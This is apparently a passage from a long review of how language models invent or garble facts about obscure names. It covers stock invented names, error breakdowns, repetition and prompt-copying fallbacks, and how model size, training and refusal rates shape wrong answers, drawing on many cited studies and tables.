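In Li's Hackergame test, GPT-4o gave the same five invented challenges for every year from 2015 to 2023, and repeated them when asked again: "Hello World", "Maze", "Calculator", "Reverse Engineering" and "Quantum Computing". DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly gave 2014 as the contest's first year, but it too filled in the individual years with generic challenges. Both models seem to have built their answers from what is typical of hacking contests. A user who asked about only one year would have little reason to suspect this, but asking GPT-4o about a second year would reveal the repetition.

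Personal names can be just as repetitive. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, used 30 prompts asking models to make up a single expert and 30 asking for a pair. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its single-expert responses and paired her with Marcus Chen in 23% of its pair responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its single-expert responses and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37% of its pair responses. GPT models favoured Elara Voss, who appeared in up to 23% of responses, but gave her no regular partner.

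These responses show that a model can use the same few names repeatedly when nothing in the prompt determines which name to use. A question about the colleagues of an unknown engineer leaves similar room for invention, so the same names could plausibly appear in the answer. The responses aren't errors, because the prompts asked for fictional people, and they don't show how often a model would put Elena Vasquez into an answer about a real museum or research paper.

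The most common names change between versions. Elena Vasquez appeared in only about 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses, and the pair no longer appeared. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by the developer, but a change in training data could have had the same effect. Each set had only 30 prompts, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

Invented people can also have a public record. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a research repository, that were attributed to two journals that don't exist. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. Nearly all the records dated from March and April 2026 but listed publication dates between 2020 and 2023. As with the invented eye condition bixonimania, a model could draw on these records and describe her as real.

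There are real people named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, so if a model wrongly lists Marcus Chen as an author, finding a researcher with that name is only weak evidence of entity confusion, especially if the model also gives that name for unrelated papers.

Dates are also easy to invent because any plausible year fits the question. In Li's tests, models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals. Capitals are also much better known, so the answer's format can explain only part of this difference.

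### Shares of each kind of error

Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, generated questions about entities with fewer than three recorded facts in Wikidata. GPT-3 answered 22.1% of the questions correctly. To find out how common each kind of wrong answer was, they read and sorted a random 100 of the answers marked wrong.

| Reason the answer was marked wrong | Share of 100 errors |
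|---|---|
| The answer was simply wrong | 45% |
| It was too general or too specific | 19% |
| The generated question was faulty | 12% |
| It was correct but worded differently | 9% |
| The question had several correct answers | 3% |
| Other problems, such as ambiguous source data | 12% |

In a sample of 100 answers marked wrong, only 45% were clearly the model's fault, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. For example, the reference answer for where the band Lovelyz formed was Seoul, so an answer of South Korea would count as wrong. At least 12% of the answers marked wrong were correct, which would raise GPT-3's accuracy from 22% to about 31% if the sample was representative.

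Kumar and colleagues did not divide the 45 wrong answers into entity confusion and fabrication, so we don't know which was more common even in this sample. None of these studies sorts a current model's answers about rare names into all six outcomes, so they don't show how often a model would confuse Edvin Munck with someone else and how often it would invent details about him.

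## Repeated text, copied prompts and nonsense

Some responses contain no answer, right or wrong. A model might list the same bridge six times, copy the question or write something meaningless. Readers can spot these failures easily, and older and smaller models often produced them. Ivgi and colleagues studied how they relate to invented facts. Their 2024 paper covers models that are now old, so it mainly shows how invented facts replaced these failures as models improved.

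### What a model does when it runs out of facts

The study covers four families of open models: Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Pythia allows the cleanest comparison of sizes because its eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same text in the same way. The researchers left out the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 because its published weights seemed to be faulty.

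They wrote or adapted four sets of prompts:

- TriviaFacts has 95 easy questions with short, complete lists of answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings.
- Qampari has 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia.
- FakeQampari replaces the subjects of the Qampari questions with invented ones.
- BioGeneration asks for biographies of 125 people, 25 from each of five levels of popularity.

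The list prompts looked like the start of a web page. One began "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", an artist who doesn't exist, and ended with the number 1 for the model to continue from. Asking for 25 items guaranteed that a model would run out of correct ones.

A program then labelled each item as correct or hallucinated the first time it appeared, and as repeated every time after that. For example, one model asked to name 25 planets in the solar system began with the eight real ones. It then added Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and repeated the last four until it reached 25. That makes eight correct items, five hallucinated and twelve repeated. The five "hallucinated" items are real objects that aren't planets, so the label covers both entity confusion and fabrication. A real manga by someone else would count the same as a made-up title.

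Ivgi and colleagues see repetition, degenerate text and hallucination as "fallback behaviors" that appear when a model lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. They rank these by complexity. Repetition is the simplest, since words that fitted the context once will probably fit again. Looser patterns, such as a sentence that recurs with a different film title each time, are more complex. New statements that are plausible but false are the most complex. If Ivgi and colleagues are right, a weak model will mostly repeat itself in cases where a stronger one would invent facts.

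### Fewer repeats and more false items

The results for Pythia followed this pattern. On the invented subjects of FakeQampari, the share of hallucinated items rose from about 15% in models with fewer than one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, or from about four items to more than seven in a list of 25. Repeats became less common. The models never declined to answer, which isn't surprising, because they were base models and a web page that began with the same words would go on to list manga.

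Part of this trade-off is automatic. Every item listed for an invented artist is either new and false or a repeat, so a model that writes more varied lists gets a higher hallucination score. The change still matters to readers, who can easily see that a list naming the same manga twenty times is useless but could mistake twenty different titles for a real answer.

The trend also appeared when the TriviaFacts prompts didn't specify a number of items. From smaller to larger Pythia models, repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list while hallucinated items roughly doubled, from 2.9 to 6.2, so the combined total fell. Even without a specified number, the models couldn't easily end their lists, because base models seldom produce the marker that ends a text.

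Biographies of very rare people gave a similar result. Larger Pythia models made more claims overall and more false claims. This can be consistent with the finding by Min and colleagues that larger models in a family are usually more precise. For example, if a small model makes 10 claims, 8 of them false, and a large one makes 30, 20 of them false, precision rises from 20% to 33% while the number of false claims more than doubles.

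Longer training had much the same effect as greater size. After only 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated itself. As training continued, it gave more correct items, more false ones and fewer repeats. Instruction tuning also reduced repeats and increased hallucinations on average, especially in the OLMo and Llama families, whose tuning was more thorough than Pythia's. The tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception because it often ended its lists early. It gave fewer items of every kind, but the share that were false hardly changed.

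### Asking only for facts the model is sure of

Ivgi and colleagues also told the instruction-tuned models to complete each list with facts they were sure of, and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all the models produced more hallucinations with this instruction than without it.

The researchers suggest that the models were "sure" of their false answers. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. The models were told to complete the list, which was still described as having 25 items, so stopping after five would have followed one part of the prompt but broken another. Some models tried harder to fill the list than before. Sun and colleagues' prompt, which offered "unsure" as an acceptable answer, reduced wrong answers. The result is therefore good evidence that this instruction failed, but weak evidence that asking for certainty always fails.

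Base models received three examples instead, each showing a short list that ended before a new one began. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often followed the examples and moved on to another topic, in some cases leaving an average of 20 of the 25 places empty. Pythia and OLMo hardly changed and still gave more than seven false items per list on average. The 410-million-parameter Pythia usually listed about five items and then repeated the whole list indefinitely, which made it appear remarkably good at stopping.

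### The order within one answer

The planet list also shows the order in which failures tend to appear. Models usually gave correct items first, then false ones and finally repeats. The team measured this as the share of neighbouring pairs of items that followed the order, which was 24 out of 24 for the planets. Every model they tested followed the order far more closely than chance would predict.

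Some of that order is guaranteed, since a repeat can't come before the original, and comparing the lists with shuffled versions doesn't obviously correct for this. The tendency to give correct items before false ones is more informative. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in GPT-4o, a stronger model. GPT-4o wrote biographies of different lengths for the 183 people from Min and colleagues' study, and the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500.

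They also tested whether early mistakes cause later ones, as Min and colleagues had suggested. When they put false details, such as a wrong date of birth, into the first sentence, precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the rest of the biography was no less accurate. Precision dropped more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. The team concludes that the model runs out of reliable facts and then adds less certain ones. If so, asking for a long biography of Edvin Munck is a bad idea even if the model gets two or three facts right.

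In longer texts, models shift gradually from inventing facts to repeating themselves. Llama 3 8B began a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky with mostly correct facts, then made up details about her parents and brothers, listed her films again in slightly different words, and finally repeated whole passages. The program that extracted the claims counted some reworded claims as new, so its totals understate the repetition.

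Ivgi and colleagues therefore added a cruder measure, the number of different tokens in a text divided by its length. Wikipedia articles typically score between 0.7 and 0.8 over their first few hundred tokens. Biographies by weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, while those by stronger models took longer to deteriorate. Some output was nonsense. One model, prompted to list 25 cardinal directions, ended up repeating the formula "North = (East + South) / 2".

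### Why randomness turns repeats into inventions

Most of these experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Chatbots usually add some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At zero the choice is greedy, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. As the temperature rose, Pythia 12B repeated itself less, but it gave more false items and fewer correct ones. Greedy decoding always picks a correct token that has a probability of 51%, but ordinary sampling misses it about half the time.

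Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, give a mathematical argument that helps to explain this. They studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and had steps in a solution in mind rather than facts about people. At each point, the training text either does something easy, such as restating an earlier point, with probability p, or makes progress with probability 1 − p. Suppose there are n possible ways to make progress, all equally common in training, and the model can't tell which one fits the present case. The best it can learn is to give the easy step probability p and each of the others

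(1 − p) ÷ n.

The same reasoning seems to apply to rare names, though neither team tested the connection. In the table's example, the easy step is restating that Munck was an engineer, with p = 0.3, and the next new fact is the town where he was born. The table shows what happens as the model narrows down the possible towns.

| Towns the model can't tell apart | Probability of each town | Greedy choice | Result of ordinary sampling |
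|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | Restate that he was an engineer | 30% restated, 7% right, 63% wrong |
| 2 | 35% | Name one of the two towns | 30% restated, 35% right, 35% wrong |
| 1 | 70% | Name the right town | 30% restated, 70% right |

With ten candidates, greedy decoding produces a repeat and sampling mostly produces a false answer, which is the temperature effect Ivgi and colleagues found. With two candidates, even greedy decoding produces a guess. A model that has learned a little more can therefore invent an answer where a weaker one would have repeated itself.

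Once a model starts repeating text, each repetition tends to make the next one more probable. A loop doesn't prove that the model lacks a fact. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) finds that several distinct mechanisms sustain repetition, and notes that training text contains a lot of repetitive material.

### Copying the prompt

A model that repeats its own list has at least started to answer, but a model can also repeat the user's words. The list experiments don't measure how often this happens, because they label only the text the model adds.

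Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied prompt copying in six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They counted a response as an echo if it began with at least 40% of the prompt's tokens, in order. For one set of prompts, they fed each model's response back to it as a new prompt, ten times. At temperature zero, the echo rate on this set ranged from 0.5% for Qwen 3.5 4B to 12.5% for SmolLM2 1.7B.

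These rates are much higher than users should expect, because the researchers were looking for prompts that provoke copying. Many of the prompts were statements of the kind an assistant makes, which give a model no obvious task, unlike a question such as "Who was Edvin Munck?" The study therefore shows that small models still copy prompts, but not that rare names cause the copying.

It also gives good evidence of how copying continues. When the team took prompts that hadn't produced echoes and forced the response to begin with the prompt's first five tokens, Gemma 3n and Qwen 3.5 continued copying about 40% of the time. Language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of these heads make the model more likely to repeat whatever followed the same token before. When the team switched off the 16 heads that did this most strongly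 in Gemma, its echo rate fell from 5.0% to zero. Switching off 16 random heads lowered it only to 4.7%. It is less clear what starts the copying. Prompts that produced echoes were more likely than others to overlap with the public training data, but most had no match there.

Examples in the prompt can keep a model on task, but they don't make its answers accurate. In *A Comparative Analysis of Conversational Large Language Models in Knowledge-Based Text Generation*, Schneider, Klettner and colleagues (2024) gave four models short database entries to turn into sentences, such as one stating that Mike Mularkey coached the Tennessee Titans. Without examples, the base model LLaMA 7B and Vicuna 7B, a version tuned on conversations, often misread the task. With three examples in the prompt, neither did.

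The researchers read 75 outputs per model for each kind of prompt, choosing those that scored worst on automatic measures. For prompts without examples, they reported inaccuracy as a share of only the on-task outputs. The table converts those figures into shares of all the outputs they read.

| Model | Examples in prompt | Off task | On task but inaccurate | On task and accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
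| LLaMA 7B | None | 65% | 21% | 14% |
| LLaMA 7B | Three | 0% | 61% | 39% |
| Vicuna 7B | None | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Vicuna 7B | Three | 0% | 48% | 52% |

The examples helped both models, but many outputs that would have been useless became fluent and wrong instead. Among on-task outputs, inaccuracy rose from 60% to 61% for LLaMA and from 41% to 48% for Vicuna. It fell slightly for the other two models, GPT-3.5 and a LLaMA the team had tuned for this task.

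Examples also give a model more text to copy. When the prompt included examples, LLaMA's output scored 0.11 for overlap with human-written sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.38 after a program removed copied labels, instructions and examples. The prompt contained all the facts, so the errors came from misreporting them. The experiment therefore can't show how examples would affect answers about rare names that a model gives from memory.

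### Current models

Nobody appears to have measured how often current models loop or copy the prompt when a user asks about a rare name. The closest evidence comes from Dasu and colleagues, who tested 17 models on invented software packages and impossible tasks. Twelve of the models date from 2025 or 2026, and all but one ran at temperature zero, where loops are most likely. Even so, they classed only 46 of the 6,137 responses as degenerate, a category that includes placeholders and empty answers as well as repeated text. In 33 of these, the model used up its token limit before answering. That leaves about 13 responses that could have contained loops or nonsense, compared with well over a thousand confident fabrications.

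Newer models can still loop on tasks that encourage it. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test from long calculations and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 5–7% of the tasks, depending on whether it reasoned first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also looped on 5–7%. Neither looped on a sample of difficult academic questions, which are probably more like questions about rare names. Some smaller open reasoning models looped on more than half of the puzzles and calculations.

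Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and looping, but Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models in a family looped more on competition mathematics. At temperature zero, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the 32-billion-parameter model whose output it was trained on. The smaller model also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). This fits the idea that loops appear when a model lacks what it needs to continue, although here that was a step in a proof or calculation rather than a fact.

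Strange inputs can have a similar effect. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a program to assemble prompts token by token, some of which made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses. They tested for repetition only in ten open models, not in these two. They warn that the probabilities they report apply to these artificial prompts and don't estimate how often users would see such behaviour.

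Reasoning models can also run out of tokens before they answer, even when they don't repeat themselves. The large model MiniMax-M3 reached its limit of 16,384 tokens without answering on 28 of the 361 requests from Dasu and colleagues, though its reasoning was coherent. When the team raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, 23 of the 28 responses finished. But at most three of the 28 requests named an invented package, programming feature or protocol, because 17 belonged to the group of theoretical impossibilities, which includes some invented algorithms, and eight were solvable. MiniMax-M3 seems to have reasoned longest about impossible tasks and to have accepted or rejected invented packages fairly quickly.

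Unfinished responses can distort other measurements. The model that graded the answers often labelled empty ones as refusals until the team added a rule against it. Without such a rule, a benchmark could count a model as having sensibly declined when it had only run out of tokens. Excluding unfinished responses, as Jung and Gonen did in PhantomBench, causes a different problem, because the rate then covers only the questions that the model finished answering.

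The best-known recent case of a chatbot repeatedly correcting itself involves an emoji rather than a name. There is no seahorse emoji, but many people remember one. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* describes how ChatGPT, running on GPT-5, produced and rejected dozens of other emojis when a user asked about it. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI identified the false memory. Each wrong emoji was probably easy for ChatGPT to detect once it had produced it, because a horse is plainly not a seahorse. A false birth year for Edvin Munck looks no different from the true one, so it gives a model much less basis for correcting itself.

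## Comparisons between smaller and larger models

Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, including questions about rare names, but they don't always give fewer wrong answers, because that also depends on how often they guess.

### How more knowledge can come with more wrong answers

The rates are connected by a simple identity:

wrong-answer rate = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate.

Suppose a small model answers 20% of questions correctly and has a guess rate of 50%, while a larger one answers 40% correctly and has a guess rate of 80%.

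| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 20% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 40% | 67% |
| Larger | 40% | 60% × 80% = 48% | 12% | 55% |

The larger model has learned twice as much but still gives more wrong answers. Its guess rate would have to be below 67% to avoid this. However, its answers are more likely to be right than the smaller model's, so both "larger models hallucinate more" and "larger models hallucinate less" could describe this pair.

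### Recall by model size and topic

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", which has 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex database, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which has 32. The prompt told the models to give only the list, and they produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested. Because almost every model kept answering, the study tests knowledge fairly cleanly, but it can't show whether larger models decline to answer more often.

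An automated service, SourceVerify, looked up each reference and compared its details with those of real publications. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) each carry 25% of the weight, the authors 20%, and the year and venue 15% each. A matching detail scores 1, a contradicted one −1 and an unconfirmed one 0, with part credit for abbreviations and partial matches. Missing details don't count, and a negative total becomes zero. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier scores

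(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75 = 0.6.

Another model then judged relevance. A partly relevant reference keeps half its score and an irrelevant one gets nothing.

One member of the team co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four organised the check against human reviewers. The service's ratings matched the reviewers' in 94.4% of cases, and it never rated a fabricated reference as real. All 17 disagreements involved real papers that it couldn't confirm, each cited with at least one factual mistake, so the scores are, if anything, slightly too low.

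The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Smith and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The paper defines P only as the parameter count, but the formula works only with P in billions. If P were 8,000,000,000, even the topic with 32 works would get a near-perfect score. With P = 8, the sum for that topic is 1.34 + 0.69 − 5.19 = −3.16, and the predicted quality is 0.04.

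| Model size | Topic with 32 works | Topic with 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.81 |

According to the formula, a large model can do better on an obscure topic than a small model does on a popular one. A 405-billion-parameter model should reach a quality of 0.5 on a topic with about 800 works. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 220,000 works, and an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 240 million, which is far more than any topic in the study has.

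Smith and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of signal and noise. A network represents more concepts than it has independent directions, so the representations overlap and interfere. Frequent concepts have a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. They say the results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

### From templates to real papers

The formula describes an S-shaped curve with a floor, where models produce almost nothing real; a ramp, where quality rises with model size and topic frequency; and a ceiling, where quality levels off.

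The smallest models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B gave 215 references, but only 22 could be verified. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. These surnames are probably stock names, like Elena Vasquez, that the model uses where a name is expected.

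As models get larger, real papers gradually replace templated references, but many of the references still have some details wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, 30% of references were fully verified and 42% were unverified, compared with 63% and 18% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 72% and 13% for the 405-billion-parameter base model. Most of the remaining references were real papers with errors or cases that needed a human check. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but they can take more work to catch, because a real title with the wrong year is harder to spot than a nonexistent sixth edition of *Polyarchy*.

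GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, near the top of the curve. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85, so the largest open models may not have reached the ceiling.

Larger models also recalled less famous papers. Among correctly recalled references, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. But even 806 is far above the median of 7 in the collection that Zhong and colleagues used to test author lists. The models could choose which papers to name, so they never had to recall an obscure one. The study therefore tests whether models know about obscure topics, which is easier than recalling a particular obscure paper.

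### How far to trust the formula

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.60). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. The differences the formula doesn't explain can be large. It predicts the same score for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but Llama averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 averaged 0.05. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.22, which is lower than the Llama model's score even though Gemma is more than three times as large.

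Nearly all the models (37 of 38) tended to do better on topics with more works, but it is less clear why. Smith and colleagues couldn't change how often a topic appeared in training, and S counts works in a database instead of mentions in training text. The number of works also determines how many correct references exist, so a model asked for ten references on a topic with 32 works has far fewer chances to name a real one than a model asked about energy. Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, which removed relevant documents from the training text, is better evidence that frequency itself matters.

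DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. The team also used the formula to estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding can't explain the difference. Changing only the coefficient for size by its standard error of 0.09 moves that result to about 18 or 66 trillion. Like the extrapolation by Kandpal and colleagues, this one assumes that only size changes. It supports the conclusion that scaling is a slow way to learn obscure material, but the figure of 50 trillion deserves little weight.

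### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's benchmark, which includes the questions about computer scientists, comes closer to testing rare names because its questions ask for particular facts. Li sorted the 1,400 questions into seven equal tiers using six "landmark" models, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that no landmark could answer. A first-tier question asks for the capital of Norway, a fifth-tier question asks when Eliot, Maine, was founded, and a seventh-tier question asks which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada).

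Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and found that, with N in billions of parameters,

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N.

A tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points, and a doubling adds about 5. The line predicts 39% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 66% for a 405-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages over the seven tiers. A tenfold increase adds about 30 points in the fourth tier, 8 in the sixth and only 2 in the seventh, so a much larger open model is nearly as likely as a smaller one to fail on the most obscure facts.

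The R² of this fit is 0.91, much higher than the 0.60 for scholarly references. Much of the difference probably comes from averaging, since Li fits one overall score per model, while Smith and colleagues fit a separate score for every topic. When they average over topics, size alone reaches an R² of 0.79. Li's selection of questions probably also raises the R². Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark model answered them correctly and a larger one did not. This removed some ambiguous questions, but it also means that part of the relationship between size and score comes from how the questions were chosen.

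### Fewer wrong answers among open models

Li's main score gives 0 for both wrong answers and abstentions, so it doesn't directly show whether larger models make more errors. An appendix repeats the analysis with wrong answers scored −1, which raises the gain from a tenfold increase in model size from 15.9 points to 29.5. Because the two scores differ only in this penalty, the 13.6-point difference means that the wrong-answer rate fell by about 14 points for each tenfold increase in size across these models. The share of abstentions changed little.

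This is good evidence that the invented example at the start of this section, in which the larger model has a higher wrong-answer rate, isn't typical of recent open models. Larger ones mostly replaced wrong answers with correct ones. However, the average includes many easy questions, so the wrong-answer rate could fall much less for the most obscure names. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reanalysed the first version of the benchmark and also noted that smaller models guess more and decline less when they don't know.

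### Total size, active size and age

Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. For these models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better (R² of 0.67) than the number used per token did (0.41). This makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts, including those not used for a given token.

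Comparing R² values exaggerates the gap between total and active size. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most of the active sizes lie between about 10 and 40 billion parameters, and a narrow range tends to lower R². When they compared errors in estimating model size, active size was only about 13% worse than total size. Li found that mixture-of-experts models know slightly more than dense models of the same total size, while Smith and colleagues found that they do worse.

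Newer models don't seem to know many more facts than older models of the same size. In 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that factual recall scores rose by 0.13 points a month at fixed size (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at fixed size. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the factual recall analysis with several extra controls, including one for the model's developer, and still found no meaningful gain.

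A useful gain is still possible, even though none was detected. At the upper end of the interval, the gain would total about 11 points over the whole period, as much as making a model roughly five times larger. Still, the result makes it likely that open models have improved at recalling obscure facts mainly by getting bigger. Growth in size may also explain much of the rise in closed models' scores on SimpleQA, but their developers don't publish model sizes.

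### When refusals look like ignorance

Li designed the benchmark partly to estimate those unpublished sizes, by finding where a closed model's accuracy falls on the line for open models. The estimates were unstable. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the revised version puts it at about 4.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC got about 1.5 trillion after removing ambiguous questions and changing how the score handled wrong answers. In a reply, Li agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

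Refusal policy is one reason that a model's score can give a misleading estimate of its size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%. On Li's line relating scores to size, those results correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic is very unlikely to have made the new model more than twenty times smaller. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of questions and Sonnet 4 declined 85%, so Sonnet 4 probably declined many questions that it could have answered correctly. Li can't prove this, because an answer from the older model doesn't show that the newer one still knows the fact.

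Training can change the guess rate far more than size does. In the three hardest tiers, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini both had guess rates of 98–99%, while the mini and nano versions of GPT-5 had rates of 3–4%. If a model answered 30% of these questions correctly, it would answer 69% of them incorrectly at a guess rate of 98%, but only about 3% at a guess rate of 4%. Any plausible difference in knowledge between a small and a large model would have a smaller effect.

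The same caution applies to comparisons within a model family. In PhantomBench, for example, the rate of invented answers from Qwen 3 models jumped at the largest size. Comparing models that differ only in size would avoid the problem, but developers seldom give every size in a family exactly the same later training.

Accuracy also depends on the type of question. Models often got founding years wrong in Li's tests. They recalled them more often than prominence would predict for journals, and much less often for towns. Li suggests that citations constantly repeat a journal's details, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Before an audit, every database question in the two hardest tiers asked for a founding year, so results from that version reflect memory for dates more than obscure knowledge in general.

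### Old models that stopped avoiding questions

The best-known evidence that size makes models less reliable comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The models did addition, solved anagrams, transformed text, and answered questions about science and cities. The team classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

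Among base models, the wrong-answer rate and the guess rate both rose with the amount of computation used for training. Instruction-tuned models avoided questions much less often than base models and gave many more wrong answers, and GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. For LLaMA and BLOOM, Zhou and colleagues compared nine tuned models with base models of the same size and original training, so the differences within those pairs must come from tuning.

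Their guess rate has a different denominator from the one in most later studies, because "avoidant" covers any output that isn't an answer. By this definition, a small base model that responds to a question about a city with irrelevant text has avoided the question. If a larger model names the wrong city, the guess rate goes up, although neither model detected that it lacked the answer. Similarly, false items replaced repeated ones as the Pythia models increased in size. The early small models were safer mainly because irrelevant text and repetition are obvious failures.

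Only the questions about cities directly test rare names. One asks for the most populous city less than 39 km from Akil. The team rated questions as harder when they involved less popular places. Avoidance rose only weakly with difficulty in the last three GPT models, and most other models showed no such pattern. By contrast, GPT-4 declined to answer far more often for rare entities in Head-to-Tail, where the prompt offered "unsure" as an option. Prompt wording may explain part of that difference.

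### Errors that build up within an answer

Chakrabarti (2026) claims in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that a larger model starts an answer more accurately, but its accuracy falls faster as the answer continues. The study covers Qwen3 models of six sizes and smaller sets of OLMo and Llama models. Claude used web search to check the claims in the models' responses to 401 general prompts, and a statistical model then estimated the error rate at the start and end of a response.

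The table gives the results for Qwen3. The two right-hand columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published starting rates and relative rises.

| Model | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
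| 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The relative rise in unsupported claims from the start to the end of an answer is eleven times as large for the 32B model as for the 0.6B model, mainly because the 32B model starts with so few. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the 4B model. The 32B model has fewer unsupported claims at the end of its answers than the 1.7B model has at the start, so it is the best of these models for avoiding errors, despite what the paper's title suggests.

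Chakrabarti shows that the deterioration is statistically significant in nearly every case, so it isn't an artifact of the small starting rates. Measured by the change in log-odds, which avoids dividing by the starting rate, the deterioration becomes steeper with model size up to 4B and then changes little. The evidence that it keeps getting worse with size is therefore much weaker than the relative figures suggest.

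The same issue affects a comparison of consecutive claims. For the 0.6B model, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 80% of those that followed an unsupported one. For the 8B model, the rates were 29% and 50%. The ratio of the second rate to the first rises from 1.08 for the smaller model to 1.71 for the larger one, which Chakrabarti takes as a sign that errors lead to more errors in larger models. But the 8B model makes fewer errors in both situations. Unsupported claims could also cluster without one causing the next, because some parts of a subject are harder than others.

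To test causation, Chakrabarti lowered the probability of some tokens on which a model disagreed with a larger one as the model wrote its answer. This removed 35–74% of unsupported claims from the rest of the response. The intervention kept the average disagreement between the models constant, but it used the larger model's probabilities at each step, so some of the improvement could come from the larger model's knowledge. The experiment that planted false details in GPT-4o's biographies tested more directly whether one error leads to another, and it found almost no effect.

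### More claims in longer answers

Answer length can also make a larger model look worse. Chakrabarti reports the number of claims and the share supported for 64 biographies. Multiplying them gives the approximate counts in the last two columns.

| Qwen3 model | No claims made | Claims per biography | Supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 3% | 4.5 | 9% | 0.4 | 4.1 |
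| 1.7B | 0% | 6.4 | 13% | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 4B | 2% | 7.3 | 28% | 2.1 | 5.2 |
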